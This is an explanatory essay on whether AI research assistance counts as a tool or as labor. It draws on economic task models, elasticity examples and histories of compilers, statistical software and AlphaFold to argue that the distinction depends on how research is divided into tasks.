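# Is AI research assistance a tool or a form of labor? Whether the distinction is well defined

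## What do people mean by calling AI a tool or a form of labor?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now contribute to many stages of scientific research, especially research on AI itself. At the companies that build the leading systems, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps toward a goal) write code, launch experiments and analyze results. Some people who try to forecast AI's effect on the pace of research call it a research tool, like the microscope or the spreadsheet, while others call it a new supply of research labor, as if the companies had hired many more staff.

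The choice of word affects forecasts of research progress. Someone who calls AI a tool will probably expect roughly the same benefits that earlier tools brought. If they instead count AI systems as researchers, they can project an enormous workforce within a few years and will expect research to speed up accordingly.

### The argument about past tools

Sceptics begin with the record of computing. The Conversable Economist blog post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the Stanford economist Charles Jones on today's desktop computer, which has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s: "But you and I are not 100 million times more productive". US growth stayed near 2% a year over that period. In lecture slides, Jones extends the point to 150 years of automation, including semiconductors and the internet. Scientific American's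 *Don't Panic. AI Isn't Coming to End Scientific Exploration* makes a similar argument about science, saying that tools that once seemed revolutionary are now ordinary parts of the research kit and that AI may be about to join them.

The reply is that those were tools and AI will be labor. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe how AI could sharply accelerate its own development. The process begins when "AI systems expand the effective R&D [research and development] workforce". They estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at running costs like today's, one leading developer's computing hardware could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

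One reply is that earlier tools replaced labor too. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call AI "the latest form of automation" and point to the combine harvester, which replaced people threshing by hand, and to the software that does the work of typists and travel agents. They estimate that 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (the part of output growth that more capital and more labor do not explain) in US private business from 1950 to 2023 would have vanished if machines had taken over no further tasks, while machines and workers kept improving at their actual rates. The figure is preliminary and depends on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over in which years, so it's best to rely only on its direction. That direction supports the reply, because it suggests that machines contributed mostly by taking over work. Calculators and compilers are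 examples from research.

This exchange helps each side less than it might hope. The sceptics' growth figures measure incomes, not scientific discovery, and growth could have been steady even if tools helped a great deal. Jones (2025) expresses economic growth as research productivity multiplied by research effort, with productivity falling while effort rises. Computers and the internet may have kept growth from slowing, a possibility Jones himself raises.

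The rejoinder also has a limit. If earlier tools replaced labor and growth did not accelerate, then replacing some labor is not enough to cause acceleration, but replacing much more of it could still have an effect. Chan and colleagues argue along these lines. They grant that past technologies also helped to improve themselves, as when better chips run better chip-design software, but they argue that AI differs in how large a share of R&D tasks it takes over. This is a difference of degree, which can be described without the word "labor".

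*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests that AI differs in kind from the machines of the industrial revolution, which automated physical but not intellectual labor, because AI extends automation to intellectual labor. But a calculator already does intellectual work, so that can't be quite what separates AI from earlier tools.

### The task view of work

Economists who write about automation mostly treat a job as a bundle of tasks, and assume an employer gives each task to a person or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. Jones and Tonetti trace this task view to Joseph Zeira's work of 1998 and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's work from 2018 onward. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, applies it to research, where the tasks might be defining a question, choosing an approach, collecting data, analyzing it and writing up the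 results.

Suppose a lab needs to check the references in a paper. An assistant who earns $40 an hour and checks 20 references in that time costs the lab $2 per reference. The lab won't use a program that costs $3 per reference. At $2 it has no reason to prefer either, and below $2 it will use the program. Jones and Tonetti conclude from this that the switch itself gains the lab nothing, because the two costs are equal at that moment. The gain comes later, as the program keeps getting cheaper and the assistant does not. We should therefore not expect output to jump visibly on the day a machine takes over a task, even if the takeover matters a lot in the long run.

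### Four meanings of the words

When people call AI a "tool" or "labor", they may be referring to any of four things: who performs a task, what happens to the demand for researchers, who directs the work, or whether the lab buys the input or pays it a wage.

Calling AI a tool can mean that it augments people, making them more productive at a task they still do, as when an editing program flags errors while a programmer types. Calling it labor then means that it automates the task, taking over what a person did before. People use these terms loosely, however. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2025) presents AI as a tool that augments scientists' judgment, but also assumes that it may replace the scientists altogether for some tasks. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop about automating AI research, does not separate augmentation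 from replacement short of full automation, because real workflows mix the two in complicated ways.

Jones and Tonetti give a reason why the two are hard to distinguish. Economists have long wondered whether a better computer is like having more computers or like giving its user more hours in the day. In the task view, the computer improves only at the tasks it performs. This doesn't make the user more skilled at the remaining tasks, but the user can still become more productive overall, because the remaining tasks are worth more when the computer does its part faster. An improvement that seems to augment a person may therefore be automating some of that person's tasks.

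The two words also suggest different effects on the demand for researchers. "Tool" suggests that AI is a complement to researchers, meaning that cheaper AI raises demand for them, while "labor" suggests that it is a substitute, meaning that cheaper AI lowers demand. Which effect occurs depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%.

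A hypothetical lab spends $20,000 a week on research work, half on AI and half on people. An hour of researcher time costs $100, as does the amount of AI work the lab counts as an hour, so it buys 100 hours of each. Then the price of AI halves while the budget stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, the lab moves to four hours of AI for every hour of researcher time, and buys about 267 hours of AI and 67 of researcher time. If the elasticity is 0.5, the ratio rises only to about 1.4 to one, and the lab buys about 166 hours of AI and 117 of researcher time. Researcher hours fall by a third in the first case and rise by 17% in the second. At an elasticity of exactly 1, they would not change.

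This result depends on the budget being fixed. A lab that gets more research for its money may spend more, and then the demand for researchers can grow even if the elasticity is above 1.

AI can also replace people at one task and raise the demand for them at another. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task, but the tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so a shortage of some tasks limits total output even when others are abundant. Charles Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Anyone who quotes an elasticity therefore has to specify what is being substituted for what. Jones and Tonetti note that the elasticity between capital and labor as a whole differs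 from the elasticity between tasks once firms can move tasks from people to machines.

Researchers in the natural sciences and in AI are more often thinking of autonomy, meaning who directs the work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found that they expected a gradual shift from "assistants" or "tools" to "autonomous AI developers". *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes research settings in which the human scientist does little more than set the objective, prompt the system and supervise it, and concludes that tool, collaborator and discoverer are becoming harder to tell apart.

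This meaning is separate from the question of whether AI replaces people. Eren and Perez (2025) write in the abstract of *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI has gone from "mere computational tool" to "active collaborator", but that for now it must augment human judgment, not replace it. *The Agentification of Scientific Research* (2026) counts AI as a collaborator rather than a tool once its contribution is comparable to a student co-author's. That criterion measures the size of a contribution more than its independence, since students often work on problems that a supervisor has chosen.

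Classifying AI by ownership and payment gives yet another answer. A lab pays wages for labor and buys or rents capital. By this standard AI is capital, because using it means paying for chips, electricity and access to software. Benjamin Jones accordingly groups AI with microscopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators as "machines", and assigns a price to machines and a wage to people.

But the same spending looks like labor when it is measured by how much work it provides. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models AI research with a fixed stock of computing hardware in the role that capital plays in standard growth models. Multiplying that stock by the efficiency of the software gives an amount of research work in researcher equivalents, and Tadepalli likens gains in efficiency to population growth among automated researchers. One of the people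 Field and colleagues interviewed said that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1,000,000 in AI researchers' salaries. The two descriptions are compatible because "capital" refers to what the lab pays for and "labor" to the work it gets in return.

### One agent, several verdicts

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether removing duplicated text from the training data improves a language model. The researcher writes down which models to train, on what data, and what to measure. An AI agent then writes the code, starts the training runs, restarts the ones that crash and returns a table of results. The agent has taken over what Toner and colleagues describe as the typical work of a research engineer, which includes writing experiment code, monitoring runs and fixing bugs. They describe designing experiments and interpreting surprises as typical work for a research scientist.

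The agent is labor if classified by who performs the task, since it has taken over work a person used to do, but a tool if classified by who directs the work, because the researcher chose the experiment. The lab also groups it with tools in its accounts, as a computing expense.

The effect on demand for human labor depends on the lab. Suppose each experiment used to take 10 hours to specify and 30 hours to run, and the agent eliminates the 30 hours. A lab that runs the same number of experiments now needs a quarter of the human hours it needed before. A lab that runs six times as many needs 60 hours of specifying for every 40 hours of total work it needed before, so it has to find more people. The same agent doing the same tasks is a substitute for researchers in the first lab and a complement to them in the second, while it is a substitute for engineers in both.

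A human technician given the agent's written instructions would have no more say over the experiment than the agent had, so by the standard of autonomy the technician would count as a tool. Hardly anyone would accept that, so autonomy alone can't be what people mean when they call a technician labor. If the agent chose the next experiment itself, it would no longer count as a tool by that standard, but the accounts would still show a bill for computing.

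### What a well-defined distinction would have to do

A distinction between tool and labor can settle the argument about past tools only if it classifies cases consistently. Two people who agree on the facts about an agent should classify it the same way, however they describe the work. The same standard should also apply to old and new cases, so that AI doesn't count as labor for doing what a calculator did as a tool.

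To be useful, the distinction would also have to predict something about the pace of research. Classifying AI by ownership gives fairly consistent answers but doesn't seem to predict the pace. In Tadepalli's model, human work and AI work add up on any task that AI can perform, and calling the AI part capital or labor changes none of the results. Autonomy could affect the pace if the time people spend supervising AI is the bottleneck, but would matter much less otherwise.

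Benjamin Jones works out AI's effect on a research field from the share of tasks AI can perform, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit total output. These quantities help predict the pace of research, and using them doesn't require deciding whether AI is a tool. But they are all matters of degree, so "labor" would name a difference of kind only if the pace of research began to behave differently past some point on these scales.

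## Did earlier research tools replace labor?

Calculators, compilers, mathematical software, DNA sequencing machines and protein structure prediction each took over a task that people in research used to do. The effects on those people varied a lot. Compilers are the best documented, because the engineers who built them wanted to show how much work compilers saved.

### Calculators

*The Education of a Computer* (Hopper, 1952) describes how a mathematician solved a problem before electronic computers, using formulas, tables, pencil and paper, and doing the arithmetic by hand. Calculating machines took over the arithmetic. Hopper gives no figure for the time saved, but the occupation of human computer, someone who carried out long calculations for others, disappeared. Mathematicians kept their jobs but now had to tell the machine which arithmetic to do, so in Hopper's account they became programmers.

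### Compilers and "automatic programming"

Early computers could only follow instructions in their own numerical code, so a programmer had to spell out every step and decide where in a tiny memory each number would go. John Backus, who led the IBM group that built FORTRAN, one of the first widely used programming languages, remembers this work as fun in *Programming in America* (1976) because it took so much ingenuity to fit a problem to the machine at all. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981), he recalls that programmers in 1954 were convinced no machine could do their work efficiently. They had some reason to think so. The systems they had tried slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, and promoters had credited some of them with an almost human grasp of what the user wanted, when they actually did clerical work clumsily.

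Programming by hand was expensive. According to Backus, a computing center's programmers usually cost at least as much as its computer, and a quarter to a half of the computer's time went to debugging. Programming and debugging could therefore make up three-quarters of the cost of running the center.

A compiler is a program that translates a description of a calculation into machine instructions. People called this "automatic programming" because "programming" meant writing machine instructions. They used the phrase loosely, and for some it meant little more than letting programmers write short names instead of numerical codes. But it was a serious description of what engineers were trying to do. Grace Hopper, who wrote one of the first compilers, held the title of Director of Automatic Programming Development, according to the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper*.

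Hopper's compiler worked from a library of subroutines, which are short tested programs for operations such as taking a sine. To compute e^(−x²) sin cx, the mathematician broke the formula into five elementary steps and listed the subroutine for each one, with its inputs and outputs. The compiler then found the subroutines, adjusted their memory addresses, wrote the instructions that passed numbers from one to the next, and joined everything into a program. Hopper wrote that "the compiling routine is the programmer", and that with a well-stocked library it reduced programming from weeks to hours.

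FORTRAN went further by accepting formulas in something close to ordinary algebra. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) describes a programmer who took a one-day course, consulted the manual, and wrote 47 statements in four hours. The computer turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong output, but the programmer found and rewrote the faulty statement, and the program then worked. The programmer estimated that coding the same job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging.

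Backus and colleagues warn that a case chosen by a system's developers is a poor measure of the system's usefulness, and this one looks favorable. It produced about 21 instructions per statement, whereas a year later Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, gave an average of seven, not counting library subroutines.

The 1958 paper has better evidence on cost. A contract programming company had kept careful records of jobs written by hand and in FORTRAN, and each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with FORTRAN. Programming often took a tenth of the time from start to finish. Programming and debugging by hand had made up half to three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, so if the other costs stayed the same, FORTRAN would have cut the total cost by roughly 38% to 56%. By 1958, FORTRAN was producing more than half of the instructions for the IBM 704 computers whose users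 had reported on it.

The effect on demand for workers depended on which part of the work they did. In *Automatic Coding for Digital Computers*, Hopper (1955) describes three separate jobs. Analysts defined the problem, programmers drew up detailed flow charts for a particular machine, and coders turned the charts into instructions. She wrote that automatic coding might someday "replace the coder or release him to become a programmer". None of these papers gives the number of coders who were replaced or who became programmers. Coding has since disappeared as a separate job, while far more people work as programmers than in the 1950s.

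Backus suggests that the growth came partly from people wanting more programs once programming took less work. For example, people were using FORTRAN to write a program that proved theorems in geometry. They expected it to run to about 16,000 machine instructions, and some of them felt they could hardly have attempted it by hand.

The meaning of "programming" also changed. Writing FORTRAN statements was at first a way to get the computer to do the programming, and later became what people meant by programming. Anyone who looks back with the later meaning in mind will see the compiler as a tool that helped programmers and overlook the work it took over from them. That probably explains much of why compilers now seem so obviously tools.

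### Mathematical and statistical software

Hopper's 1952 paper also describes an early algebra program. Mathematicians who needed the derivatives of a function had to work out the formulas by hand. A routine that Hopper called a differentiator would take the function and the number of derivatives wanted, derive the formulas, and pass them to the compiler. She does not report any time savings.

Machines completely took over both arithmetic and differentiating formulas, but only the automation of arithmetic eliminated an occupation. This seems to be because arithmetic was the human computer's entire job, whereas differentiating formulas was only one of a mathematician's many tasks.

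Statistical software took over calculations that researchers used to do by hand, and left them to choose the method and check the data. Checking can take substantial work. In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2016 study that found errors caused by Excel in one in five genetics papers. Excel had converted the gene name Septin 2 into a date, for example. Nobody copying gene names by hand would make that mistake, so the time saved on calculation somewhat overstates the gain. Researchers also tend to run more analyses when each one takes seconds. There is little sign that the software reduced demand for people who understand statistics.

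### DNA sequencing machines

Researchers used to read the order of the letters in a stretch of DNA by eye, from bands on a film, until sequencing machines took over the reading. Hill and Stein (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that sequencing is now cheap and routine, and that databases hold hundreds of millions of protein sequences as a result. It is hard to say how many of the people who read films moved to other work.

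Sequencing machines had a clearer effect on the next stage of research. A DNA sequence gives the chain of amino acids that makes up a protein but not the shape the chain folds into, which largely determines what the protein does. Fewer than 0.1% of sequenced proteins have a known structure. The machines therefore created a huge supply of proteins that researchers might want to study, and the work of finding their structures became the scarce input.

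### Protein structure prediction

To find a protein's structure by experiment, a team has to copy the gene, make and purify the protein, image it with X-rays or an electron microscope, and build a model of the atoms from the images. Hill and Stein estimate that each structure takes months to years of work and costs about $100,000 or more. Most attempts fail. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) cites a large program designed for speed in which fewer than 3% of the chosen proteins yielded a published structure.

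AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence without any new experiment. In July 2021, researchers suddenly gained access to hundreds of thousands of its predictions, many of them nearly as accurate as experiments. If prediction simply replaced experimental work, the number of experiments should have fallen.

Structure prediction hasn't replaced experiments. Hill and Stein find that researchers still solve structures by experiment at almost the same rate, but now use predictions as templates instead of building each structural model from scratch. They caution that continuing to run as many experiments may not be the best use of the money. Scientists with permanent jobs may prefer to keep doing what they were trained to do, and they may come to trust predictions more as the prediction models improve.

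Mohnen and Gans find that AlphaFold2's effect depends on the type of experiment. A prediction reduces the value of an experiment that would only reveal the protein's basic shape, but it lowers the cost of experiments that start from that shape, such as finding how the protein moves or how a drug binds to it. They compare proteins whose whole structure AlphaFold2 predicts confidently with proteins for which it has no usable prediction. New experimental structures rose by 41% for the first group relative to the second, and follow-up structures for proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. Structures of previously unsolved proteins did not increase. These results can fit with Hill and Stein's flat total if part of the relative increase came from researchers switching between proteins.

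Google DeepMind (2025) cites a more favorable figure, from an analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold2 submit over 40% more novel structures, and that these are more likely to be unlike known ones. Mohnen and Gans find the opposite about novelty. The analysis, which Google DeepMind commissioned from the Innovation Growth Lab, measured an association between use and output. Hill and Stein cite evidence that structural biologists who were already highly productive were more likely to adopt AlphaFold2, so comparing users with non-users probably overstates its effect.

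### Narrow tasks and the people around them

Someone who thinks AI is different can accept this history but argue that each of these tools did one narrow thing. A person had to decide what to use it for, prepare the input, and combine the output with the rest of the research. On this view, a tool performs one step of a job for which a worker is responsible. *The Role of AI in Facilitating Interdisciplinary Collaboration* (2025) describes AlphaFold this way, concluding that it augments structural biologists' work at specific stages but does not replace it.

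In 1955, Grace Hopper warned that her compilers could not define a problem or adapt it to a computer, and that they "only eliminate the clerical part of the job". She estimated that defining the problem, analysis and programming took 85% of the preparation time, and coding and debugging took 15%. If she was right, a compiler could save at most 15% of that time.

Backus and colleagues saw the proportions differently, writing that in many cases making the general plan was a small job compared with devising and coding the machine procedures. Part of the difference may be that Hopper counted detailed flow charts as programming rather than coding, and the two groups also had different users. Still, two leading developers of compilers, writing two years apart, disagreed about whether a compiler took over a small part of the work or most of it. They disagreed about coverage, which they could have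 settled by measuring how people spent their time.

A person always had to specify the use of the tool, but what the person specified kept changing. Programmers first specified every instruction and memory address. With Hopper's compiler they specified a list of subroutines, and with FORTRAN a set of formulas. Each time, the machine took over part of what had counted as specifying the problem. Hopper expected this to continue, with further types of routine adding "higher levels of operation" above the ones she had built.

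Earlier tools also joined results together. Hopper's compiler did little more than connect existing subroutines, a job programmers had done until then.

So the reply describes a real difference between these tools and a human researcher, but the difference seems to be only that the tools do fewer of the tasks. Specifying and joining are made up of tasks, and machines were already doing some of them by the 1950s. The difference would be one of kind only if there were some part of specifying that machines couldn't take over gradually, or some change that happened only once people did none of it. The history can't rule out the second possibility, because in all these cases a person still decided what the work was for.

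### What happened to the pace of research

The best-known study of research productivity, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), found that it has fallen. We might expect research to have sped up instead if machines had been taking over research tasks. The study defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year, but sustaining that rate now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. By this measure, each researcher now contributes about one-eighteenth as much.

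For the US economy as a whole, the working-paper version by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimates that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall reflects increased effort that did not speed up growth, while slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. The size of the decline depends on which research is counted. For computer chips, it ranges from a factor of 8 with a narrow definition of the relevant research to about 350 for Intel alone, but productivity falls by every measure.

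Critics have objected to measuring research productivity by a growth rate. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first one did, and it seems unsurprising that this takes more people. An essay published by the OECD makes the same point with corn. From 1980 to 2008, US agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, but the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1% because yields were already higher. Measured in bushels, research was as productive as ever, and measured in transistors it became far more productive during the decades when computers were spreading through laboratories. Whether research sped up therefore depends partly on whether it is measured by growth rates or by absolute gains.

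Others dispute whether growth measures ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, track patenting by US firms over 45 years and find that patents per unit of research spending have increased, but that firms grow more slowly than they used to after accounting for their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending has risen by about 50% since 1977, although the data are too variable to be sure it rose at all. The ratio could also rise because firms choose to patent more. To address this, Fort and colleagues count breakthrough patents, whose text is unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, and find three times as many per research dollar as in 1977. However, the average patent's stock market value has fallen. Asterisk attributes this to markets rewarding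 innovation less, but the patents could also be less useful.

Individual topics may also be exhausted while research as a whole is not. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) sorted more than 300,000 economics papers into 90 topics. They found that topics typically rise and then decline as newer ones replace them, while total output, measured in papers and citations, keeps growing. These measures may be a poor guide to progress. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015 without any comparable rise in measures of progress. If they are right, tools may have sped up writing papers more than making discoveries.

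### Why steady growth is weak evidence about tools

Even if the estimates of Bloom and colleagues are right, they don't show that the tools had little effect. Measured productivity depends on both how hard the remaining problems are and how well equipped researchers are to solve them. If problems had become 410 times harder since the 1930s and better tools had made each researcher 10 times as effective, productivity would have fallen by a factor of 41. It would have fallen by the same factor if problems had become 41 times harder and the tools had made no difference.

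Bloom and colleagues also point out that if an advance in another field helps chip designers, it shows up as higher research productivity, so the decline they measure is what remains after any such help. The same should apply to better software or instruments from outside the field, including computers used to design the next computers.

Their calculation also treats tools as labor. They divide all research spending, including spending on equipment, by the average income of college-educated men to get an "effective" number of researchers. If that income is $100,000, a laboratory that buys a $100,000 sequencing machine counts as having one more researcher. The machine raises measured productivity only if it contributes more than the extra researcher would have. If it contributes the same amount, the figure doesn't change, however much work the machine takes over.

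The effect of these tools is also hard to see because laboratories adopted them gradually, and every decade brought new ones, which leaves no decade for comparison. The closest thing to a visible jump came in the 1990s, when growth in US productivity picked up by more than research effort did, and research productivity rose slightly after decades of decline. Computers were spreading quickly at the time, but businesses were adopting them as well as researchers, and the national figures can't separate the two effects.

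## Does the label depend on how finely research is divided into tasks?

Whether an AI agent is automating a task or augmenting a person depends on what counts as one task. Analyzing data could be one task or three: writing the code, fixing it and interpreting the results. An agent that writes the code has replaced a person at one step and helped the same person with the overall analysis. Both descriptions are accurate, which is the main reason to doubt that the distinction between tool and labor is well defined.

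### The same week as three tasks and as twelve

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) reports estimates from Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, that researchers spend 7.1% of their time on ideas and hypotheses, 28.6% on gathering data and 27.6% on analyzing it. That is about 3, 11 and 11 hours of a 40-hour week. The table splits those hours into smaller steps and fills in the rest of an imaginary week. An AI agent does five of the steps, and we assume for now that nobody needs to check its work.

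| Three tasks | Twelve tasks | Hours | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide what to study (6 hours) | Think of hypotheses | 3 | Researcher |
| | Read related papers | 2 | Researcher |
| | Choose a method | 1 | Researcher |
| Gather and analyze data (22 hours) | Collect the data | 7 | Researcher |
| | Clean the data | 4 | AI |
| | Write the analysis code | 5 | AI |
| | Debug the code | 3 | AI |
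| | Interpret the results | 3 | Researcher |
| Write up the results (12 hours) | Draft the text | 5 | Researcher |
| | Make the figures | 2 | AI |
| | Format the references | 1 | AI |
| | Revise with co-authors | 4 | Researcher |

With the list of twelve, AI has automated five tasks that used to take 15 hours, and has augmented none. With the list of three, it has automated none but augmented the researcher at two, since the researcher still gathers and analyzes data, in 10 hours instead of 22, and still writes up the results, in 9 hours instead of 12. Task coverage, the share of research time that goes to tasks AI can do without a person, is 37.5% by the longer list and zero by the shorter one, even though the researcher saves 15 hours in both cases.

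Dividing research into finer tasks makes AI look more like labor. If "do research" is a single task, AI automates nothing until it can do everything, but if every keystroke is a task, even a spelling checker automates some of them. Part of the contrast between compilers and coding agents comes from describing the compiler by its effect on a job and the agent by its effect on a step. People who call a compiler a tool tend to point out that programmers kept their jobs, while people who call a coding agent labor point out that it writes the code, which compilers also do.

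A standard list of tasks would make the labels consistent, but existing lists divide work at several levels. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, averages 18.5 tasks per occupation and 3.8 subtasks per task. SciNet, a database of research work, contains 26,371 task statements, some for all of science and others for a single subfield. Even one entry can cover very different amounts of work. Anthropic (2026) points out that "debugging" in O*NET could mean fixing a small error in a function or reworking a whole codebase.

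Li and colleagues treat automation as a matter of degree, which avoids the choice between calling AI a tool and calling it labor. In their model, a firm decides how accurate an AI system to pay for, and people do the remaining work. For tasks that computer vision could help with, they estimate that firms acting separately would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of the work, measured by pay. Most of the savings come from automating tasks partially.

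Some of this partial automation happens because only some of a task's subtasks are worth automating, and it would disappear with a finer list of tasks. Some happens because the AI system isn't accurate enough, so people have to resolve the cases it leaves uncertain. Dividing the task into steps wouldn't remove this second kind, but dividing it into easy and hard cases might.

### Whose task is it?

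The label also depends on whose work we are describing. Goldfarb, Gans and Agrawal, in *Automation versus augmentation* (2024), argue that "one worker's automation is another's augmentation". London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Digital maps automated that skill, and the drivers' wages fell. But the same maps let people without that knowledge work as drivers. The economists make a similar argument about medical diagnosis, where AI that replaces a doctor's rarest skill could let nurses and pharmacists do more.

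They also mention that Uber alone has more than 10 times as many US drivers as there were professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018. That comparison overstates the effect of the maps, since Uber's drivers also needed its dispatch software, but the argument doesn't depend on the size of the effect. In a biology lab, an agent that writes analysis code could replace the lab's programmer while letting a biologist who can't program run analyses alone.

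Goldfarb and colleagues concede that it isn't always obvious whether a technology replaces a human skill, and that the line between augmentation and automation "can be blurry". They take the distinction as given anyway, and say that any blurriness strengthens their case that it is not useful. They also decline to take a strong stand on which technologies belong in which category. Their main claim is therefore weaker than saying the distinction is ill defined. They can usually say which skill a machine has taken over, but deny that this shows whether workers as a group will gain or lose.

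Research is often split this way between a principal investigator, who leads the project, and a research assistant, who does much of the routine work. If the five steps that the AI agent does in the table had been the assistant's whole job, the agent would replace the assistant completely, and the investigator would still work 25 hours. If one researcher had been doing all twelve steps, the same agent would free up 15 hours of that person's time.

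*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models the relationship between investigators and research assistants who hope to start a PhD and accept low pay partly because they expect a strong recommendation letter. AI can automate the assistants' tasks, augment the best assistants, or bring weaker ones closer to the level of the best. Investigators want fewer assistants when automation dominates, while small elite teams become more valuable when augmentation does.

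In Wang's model, investigators choose automation or augmentation depending on whether they want quantity or quality. Wang assumes that those who want quantity value every publication equally, while for those who want quality, the value of N publications grows with the logarithm of 1 + N, which makes the first publication worth about seven times as much as the tenth. The first group adopts automation and hires assistants to manage projects, while the second adopts augmentation and trains assistants to come up with ideas. Two labs could therefore buy the same AI system and use it differently, one for automation and the other for augmentation. But Wang builds automation and augmentation into the model as separate effects, so we can't use the results to determine whether they are really separate.

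In the model, the investigator could also use routine work to judge how able and hard-working an assistant was, which a list of tasks and hours would miss. Cleaning data, which the table lists as four hours, was part of how labs chose future researchers. Once AI can produce polished routine work, such work is weaker evidence of ability or effort, and the investigator has to base a credible letter more on creative work they have watched the assistant do.

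*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that junior positions have become a smaller share of the company's technical hiring. Over the same period, the hours worked by AI agents grew quickly, and by August they outnumbered employees' hours by six to one. Employees also produced more as they adopted new AI tools. AI may therefore have augmented existing staff while reducing the need for new junior staff, though the company's hiring could have changed for other reasons.

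When researchers report on AI, they mostly describe how it affects a job they still do. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a survey by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), scientists said that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time back into research. AI has presumably taken over some steps of their work, but they experience it as help.

### Why neighboring steps get automated together

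The agent in the table worked unchecked, which is rarely safe. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) develop a model in which the label depends on where a person checks the work. The model starts with steps in a fixed order, which the employer groups into tasks and jobs. A step is manual if a person does it without AI, augmented if a person asks AI to do it and then checks the output, and automated if AI does it and passes the output straight to another AI step.

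Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, fetches data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. Suppose AI does the three middle steps and the data scientist checks only the report. Fetching and analysis then count as automated, and drafting counts as augmented. The three steps form a "chain", which is a single task from the data scientist's point of view. If AI did only the analysis, with people doing the steps before and after, the analysis would count as augmented, even if the AI did the same work.

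A chain of AI steps saves time because one check covers all of them. Suppose a report takes 20 minutes to check, and AI produces an acceptable one 80% of the time. If the data scientist keeps asking until a report passes, checking takes 25 minutes on average (20 divided by 0.8). The preceding analysis takes 10 minutes by hand. AI could do it with the same 80% success rate, but each check would also take 10 minutes, so checking would average 12.5 minutes. Considered alone, the analysis is quicker by hand.

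If AI does both steps in one go and succeeds at both 64% of the time, checking the report takes about 31 minutes on average, compared with 35 minutes for doing the analysis by hand and then checking an AI report. The employer should therefore automate the analysis, even though a person is better at it when that step is considered alone. This differs from the usual task view, in which an employer compares people and machines separately for each task.

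This calculation assumes that a bad analysis will be visible in the report, but in research it often isn't. For example, Excel converted gene names into dates, and the errors reached published papers. If errors in early steps are hard to see at the end, researchers will want more checks, so the chains will be shorter and more of AI's work will count as augmentation.

Demirer and colleagues tested the model's predictions by combining O*NET tasks with data on how people use Claude, and the results matched. AI tends to carry out consecutive steps. People do more of the AI-suitable steps in occupations where those steps are scattered through the workflow, and AI is more likely to do a given step in occupations where it also does the neighboring ones. A language model generated the order of the steps, so some of these patterns could reflect how it arranges similar tasks.

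Demirer and colleagues assume that job boundaries are fixed in the short run, so AI only saves time within existing jobs. In the long run, employers can redraw the boundaries. Dividing work among specialists means each person needs fewer skills, but each handoff takes time. If AI can do many consecutive steps, an employer may merge several specialist jobs into one, held by a person who oversees those steps and may need less skill than the specialists did. Small improvements in AI might change nothing for a while, until one more makes a different arrangement cheaper and changes many jobs at once.

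Companies seem to be making some of these changes. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues find that even non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their agents produce. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. If they check less of the output directly, more of the agents' work will count as automated in the chaining model, even if the agents are no more capable.

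### Counting conversations

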